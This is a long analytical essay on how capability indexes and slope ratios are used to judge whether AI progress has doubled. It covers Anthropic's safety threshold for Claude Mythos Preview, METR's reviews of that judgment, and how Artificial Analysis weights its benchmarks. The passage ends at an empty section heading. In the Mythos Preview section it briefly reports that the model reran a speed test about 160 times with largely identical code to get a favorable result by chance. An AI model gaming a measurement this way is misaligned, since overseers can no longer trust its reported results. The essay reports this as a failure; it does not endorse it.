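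The test's weakness is its rate of false alarms. On data with no acceleration, it reported acceleration in 38% of runs on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the observation window. If one period in ten contains a real doubling and the test detects every one, 100 periods will produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones (38% of the other 90), so only 23% of the alarms will be real. That share rises to 44% at the lowest false-alarm rate and falls to 17% at the highest.

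A rule that stopped development at every alarm would therefore usually stop it because of noise, unless real doublings are common. An alarm is still some evidence, since in this example it raises the probability of a doubling from 10% to 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They call the method "ad hoc" and suggest borrowing better ones from sequential testing, the branch of statistics for checking data repeatedly as they arrive.

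Fast detection and frequent false alarms probably both occur because a few months of data give only a rough estimate of a slope. If five frontier models are spread evenly over three months, with random errors of 0.05 units (a noise level from the paper's simulations), the slope of a separate line through them has a standard error of 0.25 units a year. That is almost half the long-run growth rate of 0.55. Spreading the same five models over a year lowers the standard error to 0.06. The program also searches many possible dates for a bend, which makes it more likely to find one by chance.

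The absence of an alarm is also only weak evidence that progress did not double. If progress exactly doubles, the estimated ratio eventually settles around 2, and noise leaves it below 2 about half the time. The historical figure of 1.95 is therefore compatible with a true doubling. A rule meant to catch doublings reliably needs a trigger below 2, which would cause even more false alarms.

### One acceleration, several ratios

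Epoch AI repeated the exercise on the ECI with data up to December 2025. It relaxed its entry rules to include older models, giving it 17 record-setting models over four years. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend in the trend and kept the one with the smallest errors, April 8, 2024. The best score grew by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The ratio is 1.85, which Epoch AI reports as a 90% acceleration.

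This analysis gives good evidence that progress sped up. Epoch AI resampled its data 2,000 times, and the bent line beat a single straight line in 90% of the resamples on a standard criterion (AIC) and in about 80% on a stricter one (BIC). Both criteria penalize the bent line for its extra parameters. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024. With a threshold of 2, a rule based only on the best estimate would not trigger, but a precautionary rule that triggers whenever the interval includes 2 would.

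In September 2026 Epoch AI sorted the models by type instead of date, with a trend line for each type. One line covers reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, starting with o1-mini in September 2024. The other covers non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The headline rates are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The published trend lines give 14.2 and 6.4, a ratio of 2.2, which is on the other side of the cutoff.

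Part of the difference comes from the starting point, because GPT-4 was far above the trend when it was released. In the extended data to December 2025, the best score rose by 7.2 points in the year up to GPT-4's release and by only 0.8 in the year after it. Starting the trend at GPT-4 leaves out the year of fast growth, which lowers the earlier rate and raises the ratio. Ho and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since adding older models reduced their ratio from 1.95 to 1.7.

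The shape of the fitted line can also affect when progress appears to speed up. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a lead equal to almost nine months of progress at the slower rate. Two separate lines can show this lead as a sudden jump, but a line made of two joined pieces has to steepen early to reach the later scores. That may be why the joined line bends in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

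Because the models are sorted by type, five of the ten on the non-reasoning line came out after o1-mini, so the "earlier" rate partly describes a later period. A line through only the five frontier models released before o1-mini rises by 2.3 points a year. Dividing 14.2 by 2.3 gives a ratio of about 6.

| Analysis | Models | Line | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | From 2023 | One bend | 0.352 | 0.689 | 1.95 |
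| Ho and colleagues, with older data | From 2019 | One bend | | | about 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | From December 2021 | One bend, joined | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | From GPT-4, split by type | Two separate lines | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Same scores, split at o1-mini's release | From GPT-4, split by date | Two separate lines | 2.3 | 14.2 | about 6 |

The last row is only an illustration because it rests on very few models. All five ratios are above 1, so these choices affect the finding that progress doubled much more than the finding that it sped up. No safety decision is known to have depended on any of them.

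### Acceleration without a bend

Progress may also have sped up gradually. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single bend is a simple case and that real accelerations might be more continuous. If so, a slope ratio depends on the length of the period the analyst examines.

Suppose the growth rate starts at 6 points a year and rises steadily by 4 points a year each year. If we fit a line with one bend to evenly spread data from the first three years, the best-fitting slopes are 9 and 15, a ratio of 1.67. With six years of data, the slopes are 12 and 24, a ratio of exactly 2, and the bend moves from the middle of the second year to the end of the third. A rule triggered by a ratio of 2 would then apply, even though the growth rate had risen at the same pace throughout.

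Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares smooth curves with straight and broken lines. It covers four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, which tests programming. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well they predicted the next six months. It also selected the data in four ways, one of which fills in the days between releases because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

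Three of the four measures showed an acceleration. On those three, two separate lines gave the best predictions, with a one-off jump and growth two to three times as fast for reasoning models. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted its scores best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have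 sped up as much.

### Are equal steps equal gains?

All of these ratios assume that a point gained at 150 is worth as much as a point gained at 120. A curved rescaling can therefore change them. The next table shows a hypothetical frontier that improves by 10 points a year on scale A. Scales B and C are

$$B = 100 \times 2^{(A-130)/20}, \qquad C = 300 - 100 \times 2^{(130-A)/20}$$

Both rise whenever A rises, so all three scales rank every pair of models the same way.

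| | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 110 | 50 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 120 | 71 | 159 |
| After 2 years | 130 | 100 | 200 |
| After 3 years | 140 | 141 | 229 |
| After 4 years | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| Growth per year, years 1–2 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Growth per year, years 3–4 | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| Slope ratio | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The rate of progress is steady on scale A, doubles on scale B and halves on scale C. Switching between A and B can therefore remove an acceleration as easily as create one.

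Researchers already use METR's time horizon, which curves more sharply than scale B when measured in hours. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the ECI was launched. At that rate, the steady progress on scale A would have a slope ratio of 16 in hours. Plotting the time horizon on a logarithmic scale straightens the curve again, but that also means choosing which steps to call equal.

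A slight distortion in the scale could move the ratio across the cutoff of 2, but only a large one could produce the whole acceleration. With a ratio of 1.85, the acceleration would disappear if each point gained after April 2024 were worth 46% less than a point gained before it. The ratio would reach 2 if later points were worth only 8% more. For Ho and colleagues' ratio of 1.95, less than 3% more would be enough.

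### Where the spacing comes from

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement. ECI scores look evenly spaced because the index's model assumes a logistic curve. Under that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same increase in capability as going from 73% to 88%. The formula imposes this equality, and nobody has measured it. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by convention.

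Ho and colleagues' fit with older data puts GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5-high at 2.61, so the second jump is about 1.6 times the first. This surprised them, since many people had found the first jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less noticeable, or that sparse data made the early scores unreliable. Lewis replies that the intervals come from modeling assumptions, and that there was never any reason for them to match people's impressions.

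The logistic curve makes predictions that can be tested, which is the natural argument for using it. Epoch AI plots the fitted curve for each benchmark over the actual results, so anyone can see where it goes wrong. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. They hid part of the data, fitted both versions to the rest and predicted the hidden scores. The two did about equally well, with the logistic curve accounting for 86.4% of the variation and the cut-off line for 86.8%.

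This result is reassuring for the index's rankings and long-run trend, because the index does not depend on getting the curve exactly right. But the data also don't establish which of the two shapes is correct, and the two space capability differently. On the cut-off line, the step from 50% to 73% takes about one and a half times as much capability as the step from 73% to 88%. The discrepancy should be smaller in the full index, because models take many benchmarks of different difficulty and the two shapes nearly agree in the middle of each. Still, even a small discrepancy could move a ratio that is 3% short of a cutoff past it, and the comparison covered predicted scores, not growth rates.

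More data could rule out some curve shapes. Lewis notes that chess ratings moved from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. In AI benchmarks, however, the results near 0% and 100% that would distinguish the curves are noisy.

Even perfect predictions would leave part of the question open. Suppose the logistic model is exactly right, and replace capability $C_m$ with a curved version $C'_m$, so that $C_m = g(C'_m)$ for some increasing function $g$. The predicted scores are now

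$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(g(C'_m) - D_b)\big)$$

and they are the same as before. Only the shape of the benchmark curves has changed, because they are no longer logistic when plotted against $C'$. Good predictions therefore show that there is a scale on which one simple curve describes many benchmarks. That is a real discovery about the data and a sensible reason to prefer the scale. It doesn't show that equal steps on it are equal gains in usefulness or danger.

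### Did the benchmarks change with the models?

Lewis's more specific doubt about 2024 is that the mix of tests may have shifted in favor of reasoning models. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as these models, and most of them test mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning, which the models are especially good at. Such a shift would make the index grow faster than it would have with an unchanged mix. By his calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. He suspects a similar shift in METR's task collection, in which case the time horizon would not independently confirm the acceleration.

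WeirdML fits this explanation because it is a single, unchanged test and showed no acceleration. It fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well, because its restrictive conditions may have held reasoning models back. Lewis admits that his evidence is far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be better at telling models apart, and the statistical model may be correctly accounting for that. Older benchmarks could also have shallow fitted slopes because most of the models tested on them are recent and score near the maximum.

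One way to test the idea would be to score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, so that nobody could have designed them around it. In an exchange with a reader, Lewis guessed that this would weaken the acceleration only mildly. Even a mild weakening could change the outcome of a rule triggered at 2, because a 10% drop would bring the ratio of 2.2 in Epoch AI's September analysis below that cutoff.

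## Claude Mythos Preview and the twofold-acceleration threshold

Anthropic has a safety threshold for a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and it uses slope ratios as evidence of whether a model has crossed that threshold. It first did so in April 2026, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners for cybersecurity work. The ratio was below 2, at 2 or far above 2, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. This is the closest a capability index has publicly come to determining whether a model crossed a safety threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly for reasons that do not involve the index.

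### What counts as doubling

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It applies to AI systems that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Such systems could help build better successors, which would speed up the research further.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, described the speed-up as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, which took effect five days before the Mythos Preview assessment came out, clarified that the threshold concerns overall capabilities.

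Doubling productivity is much easier than doubling the rate of progress, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example of a doubled rate of progress. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). An index shows this as a slope ratio of exactly 2 only if every ninefold gain adds the same number of points. Kaplan's later comparison of index scores with pretraining loss is also relevant to whether this condition holds.

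Under version 3.1, two conditions had to hold. Overall capabilities had to be improving at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and it had to be plausible that automated research was substantially responsible. (A model could also cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost.)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8 and still the latest version in early November, adds the condition that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions.

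For example, suppose progress would have slowed from 15 index points a year to 7 without AI, but AI tools keep it at 15. Version 3.1 would count this as a doubling, since 15 is more than twice 7. Version 3.4 would not, because 15 is no faster than before. Anthropic explains in the changelog that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold should detect the start of a runaway acceleration.

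The new wording also fixed the logic of the trend test. In April, Anthropic argued that if overall progress has not sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up either, so a straight trend line can rule out that the threshold has been crossed. The example above is an exception to that argument under version 3.1, but not under version 3.4.

With a baseline of 2018 to 2024, as in version 3.0, progress in 2025 would already have been close to the twofold threshold, even though AI systems did little AI research that year. This is because the frontier's growth rate on the public ECI nearly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models.

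### What crossing it would trigger

Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its own AI development, systematic alignment assessments and stronger internal attempts to break its safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals on its public safety roadmap.

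A model that crosses the threshold also counts as "highly capable" under the policy, which places firmer obligations on Anthropic. If Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report covering such a model, at least one outside organization must review the full version. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It promises the same if every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their precautions.

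An incorrect slope ratio could therefore affect outside scrutiny and, in some circumstances, the pace of development. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, not because of the slope ratio, and says the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Anthropic's version of the index

To measure the rate of progress, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added its own benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of Mythos Preview, calls the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic fits all the results together so that its models and other companies' models share one scale of difficulty.

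However, the two sets of results share few models and benchmarks, so Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Outsiders can apply the method to public results, but they cannot reproduce the AECI.

The weak link matters less for Anthropic's own trend. If it placed every Claude model two points too high relative to other companies' models, comparisons with those models would be off by two points, but the growth from one Claude model to the next would stay the same.

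Anthropic calculated the slope ratio from its own frontier models, using each model's best-scoring setting and leaving out any model that did not set a new record. It then fitted two-piece trend lines, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn.

| Break in the trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
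| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Anchoring cannot explain these differences, because the zero and unit cancel in a slope ratio. All three rows use the same scores and differ only in the position of the break.

### Few models and few hard tests

The ratio of 4.28 depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, the only point after the break at Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview came out just two months after Opus 4.6, so one extra AECI point adds about 6 points a year to the slope and 0.4 to the ratio.

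The ratios for the earlier breaks are steadier but close to the cutoff. With the break at Opus 4.5, raising Mythos Preview's score by roughly one point would lift the ratio from 1.86 to 2. With the break at Sonnet 4.5, any reduction in the score would take the ratio below 2. Anthropic acknowledges that it has only a few data points, but argues that the earlier trend was steady enough for a real departure to show. This argument better supports the claim that the trend bent than any estimate of how much, and even that claim calls for some caution because this kind of test often produced false positives in Ho and colleagues' simulations.

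Mythos Preview's own score is also uncertain because most of the benchmarks in the AECI are too easy for it, and results near a benchmark's maximum reveal little about a model's capability.

Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. A different but equally reasonable selection could emphasize Mythos Preview's strengths or play them down. Anthropic used the benchmarks its teams regularly track, and notes that this is also a form of selection. For instance, teams may track the skills they are working hardest to improve, which would make progress look faster than it is on other skills.

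The published error bars capture only part of this. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported the range that contains 95% of the results. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the items produces only half as much variation as drawing a new set of the same size. Resampling also cannot account for kinds of tests that Anthropic does not run.

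Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio held up. It then refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Anthropic describes the ratio as relatively stable in one passage, but concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes". Both can be true if the trend bends upward in every version but by very different amounts, and the amount determines whether the ratio reaches the threshold of 2.

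### Did AI cause the bend?

Anthropic accepts that its progress sped up before Mythos Preview. Its case depends on the second condition, that AI did not cause a doubling. The company interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details would reveal sensitive research.

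Outside readers therefore could not check the central claim, though Anthropic gave some external reviewers more detail. Still, people may misjudge how much a tool helped them, and interviews about known breakthroughs leave out many small improvements that AI may have sped up.

Another argument is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI that contributed was an older model. This is correct, but it also means the slope cannot rule out that Mythos Preview accelerates research. Only the models built with its help could provide evidence either way.

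Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average (a geometric mean) that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of 2, and that a doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply

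$$40^{0.19} \approx 2, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3$$

so a fourfold uplift would make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

Other assumptions give much more weight to productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally. The pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so a fourfold uplift doubles it. Overall progress also depends on training compute, whose growth does not speed up, so with the proportions she assumes, the overall pace would be 1.5 to 1.7 times its old rate.

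Both calculations give a result below 2, so Anthropic's conclusion in April did not depend on using its more conservative calculation. They differ in how close they place the threshold, which had become important by autumn. Cotra reports informal estimates from Anthropic staff of a 12-fold uplift from internal models. Under Anthropic's April figures, that uplift would make progress 1.6 times as fast, well short of a doubling. Cotra estimates that an uplift of about 10-fold is enough for a doubling, even after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

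The productivity estimates are disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. If the true figure was lower, the threshold was further away than the survey suggests. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree with him, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

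Anthropic also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. The contributions were real but smaller than initially thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Because Anthropic checked only the positive claims, the follow-up could lower its estimate of the model's contribution but could not uncover help that nobody had noticed.

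In its decision, Anthropic gave the most weight to its staff's extensive use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing their researchers, particularly senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. Anthropic also published examples of the model's failures. In one, it ran about 160 extra experiments on a speed test, many with identical code, to try to get a favorable measurement by chance. These examples make full replacement implausible, but they are weaker evidence against a twofold acceleration, since a model with such faults could still save researchers a great deal of time.

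Anthropic held its conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular public figures on AI's role in research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported one of the first results, that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. A figure like this describes who does the work, but the threshold depends on how fast the work would have gone without AI, which is harder to measure.

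### Opus 4.7 returns to the trend

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was an early sign that the jump might not last. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which had improved by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above this line, within the normal error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate.

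Mythos Preview belongs to a new family of models larger than Opus, so the increase in size may have produced a one-time jump while Anthropic's underlying rate of progress stayed the same. But the evidence from Opus 4.7 is limited because Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview widely only since late February, which left little time for it to affect the next release.

Opus 4.7 also had no direct effect on the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and the test uses only models that set records. This rule makes sense for tracking the best available capability. But after a large jump, it excludes models that return to the old trend until a new record is set, so evidence against a lasting acceleration takes longer to appear in the ratio.

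The baseline had also fallen since April, when Anthropic put growth up to Opus 4.6 at 15.7 points a year. A refit or a different choice of models could explain the drop to 13.6. If the baseline for the Opus 4.5 break fell by the same 13% and the later slope did not change, the ratio would rise from 1.86 to 2.15. But a refit would probably change both slopes.

### METR looks inside

METR had already questioned Anthropic's evidence on automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this and relied partly on its own tests. It criticized the small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research long before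 fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its internal monitoring for acceleration.

By August, the estimates were closer to the threshold. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI had accelerated the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

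The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than any realistic error in the estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement arose because the evidence was close to the threshold, and there is no sign that a choice of anchor or normalization caused it.

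METR published a broader investigation on the same day, November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. From all its evidence, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a ratio near 1.3 or 3.

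In April, Anthropic did not know whether the faster trend would continue. It has continued with the new models. METR's chart puts the later trend at about 29 AECI points a year, very close to the rates Anthropic had calculated for the breaks at Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The ratio of 1.9 lies between the April ratios for those two breaks, 1.86 and 2.00. The rate of 67.4 points a year, calculated from a two-month period, did not last.

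METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR's explanation differs from the one Anthropic gave in April, but the two cover different periods, and human advances could have started a speed-up that AI later sustained.

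Outsiders still cannot verify the explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. An independent group has now examined attribution, which is an improvement on April, but readers have to trust its judgment.

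### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She compares METR's conclusion that progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, with the wording of version 3.4. She also reports that Anthropic wrote in its early November stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

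A stricter reading gives a different answer. Version 3.4 requires progress to be double the fastest earlier rate and also double the rate that Anthropic would expect without AI. Suppose progress is $R$ times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would then be

$$1 + 0.2\,(R-1)$$

times the old one. With METR's estimate of $R = 1.9$, this comes to 1.18, and actual progress is only $1.9/1.18 = 1.6$ times as fast as it would be without AI. For that figure to reach 2, $R$ would have to be about 2.7, which is near the top of METR's interval. The calculation may take the 80% too literally, since it is a rough guess, and progress without AI might have slowed down instead of holding steady. In that case AI's true contribution would be larger.

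The ratio also depends on whose models form the trend. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that the AECI may understate the capabilities of earlier Anthropic models, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The weak link between internal and public results could matter here, because an error in it would shift Anthropic's scores relative to other developers' scores.

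Another possible reason is that the combined industry trend may already have been fast before October 2025, which would make any later increase look smaller. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's figures by pointing out that the public frontier had already sped up in 2024, mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025.

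Nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations may have the same cause, large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic would have adopted later than OpenAI. Each company's rate roughly doubled once. If AI coding tools had caused a separate acceleration, the industry's frontier might have sped up a second time, to about four times its original rate, but it has not. This is a serious alternative explanation for the initial bend, and it fits Anthropic's claim that human research was responsible. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI now accounts for most of the difference. Timing alone is not enough to choose between these explanations, and METR's reasons are redacted.

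The estimated acceleration also depends on the shape of the trend line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used a Claude model to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A sudden jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted the points quite well, which would be a lasting acceleration but not a doubling. This is one commenter's informal check, but METR's own range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows the same sensitivity to method.

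### Google's steadier index

Google reported a different pattern in October 2026. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to additional computing power and investment. In April, Anthropic also had one model above the trend and gave an explanation that did not involve AI-driven research. One model's score is not enough to tell whether the rate of progress has changed, so the next few Gemini models will be more informative than Argon.

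Google's explanation should be easier to check than Anthropic's was. An evaluator with access to Google's records could compare the growth in computing power with the jump in capability, as METR did at Anthropic, whereas tracing a research idea to a person or an AI tool requires much more judgment. The two companies' indexes are not comparable because each company chooses its own benchmarks. A steady trend on Google's index and a bend on the AECI could therefore reflect different rates of progress, different tests or both.

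## Benchmark weights in the Artificial Analysis index and Epoch's cyber index

The makers of public indexes also choose their own benchmarks and decide how much each one counts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, sets these weights by hand, whereas Epoch AI derives them from a statistical fit. Unlike a change of anchor, a change of weights can reorder the models, so it can affect even a comparison threshold.

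### Weights set by hand

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Version 5.0 came out in October 2026, and a small update in November did not change the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* groups the benchmarks into four categories worth 25% each.

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% |
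| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific command-line tasks | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual recall (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% |
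| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard knowledge and reasoning questions | 10% |

Even with equal category weights, how much a skill counts depends on how the company divides the tests into categories. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both require a model to work at a command line, but they belong to different categories, so command-line work makes up a quarter of the index. Individual questions also have unequal weights. Solving one more of the 40 CritPt problems adds 0.25 points to a model's index score, 75 times as much as answering one more of the 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions correctly.

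Changing the weights alone can move a score by more than a point. Raschka's online gallery of language models (2026) lists a total of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4. Raschka calculates the model's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. In June, Artificial Analysis gave 34% to agents (the forerunner of the knowledge work category), 24% each to coding and science, and 18% to general. Applying the June weights to the same four scores gives 27.2. A rule that applied at 27 would cover the model under the June weights but not the current ones.

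Artificial Analysis converts AA-Briefcase results before including them in the index average because they are Elo ratings. Elo is a system from chess that rates players by whom they beat, and here AI judges compare two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis fixes GPT-5.5 on its medium setting at 1000. It then subtracts 500 from every rating, divides by 2,000 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 gets 0.25, which adds 3.75 points to its index score. A hypothetical model rated 1700 would get 0.6, which adds 9 points, or 5.25 more than GPT-5.5 gets.

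If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,500 instead, GPT-5.5 would get 5 points and the other model 12, so the other model's lead would grow to 7. Raising the benchmark's weight from 15% to 20% would have the same effect on the lead. If GPT-5.5 were 6 points ahead on the rest of the index, it would lead overall with the current divisor but trail with 1,500. Artificial Analysis says it may update these reference values as models improve, but it freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so new entrants don't shift old scores.

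### What a new version does to levels and ranks

Artificial Analysis published nine versions of its index in 2026, four of them in September. Some changed only the grading. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that better grading in August raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely the same. Others replaced whole benchmarks. Benchmarks carried over from version 4.3 make up only half of the weight in version 5.0, counting an upgraded edition of AA-Omniscience as carried over.

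Version 4.0, from January 2026, was another large revision. VentureBeat reported that it dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. The table compares scores under the new version with the version 3.0 scores that AIgazine reported.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest setting | 73 | 51 | −22 |
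| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | −25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 |

A level threshold of 60 would have covered all three models under version 3.0 and none under version 4.0. Gemini 3 Pro also went from three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 to one point behind it, so no formula for converting thresholds between the versions could have kept every result the same. Rounding and a possible difference in the Claude setting between versions leave some doubt about the one-point lead, but the fall of more than 20 points is far too large for either to explain.

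A new version also leaves many models temporarily without a score. Raschka found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of the models in his gallery, but only 15 of those models had version 5.0 totals on November 2. He stores results from the previous version separately and does not use them to fill the gaps. A rule based on version 5.0 would also need to exclude the older results to avoid comparing models on different tests.

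### How a third model can reverse a ranking

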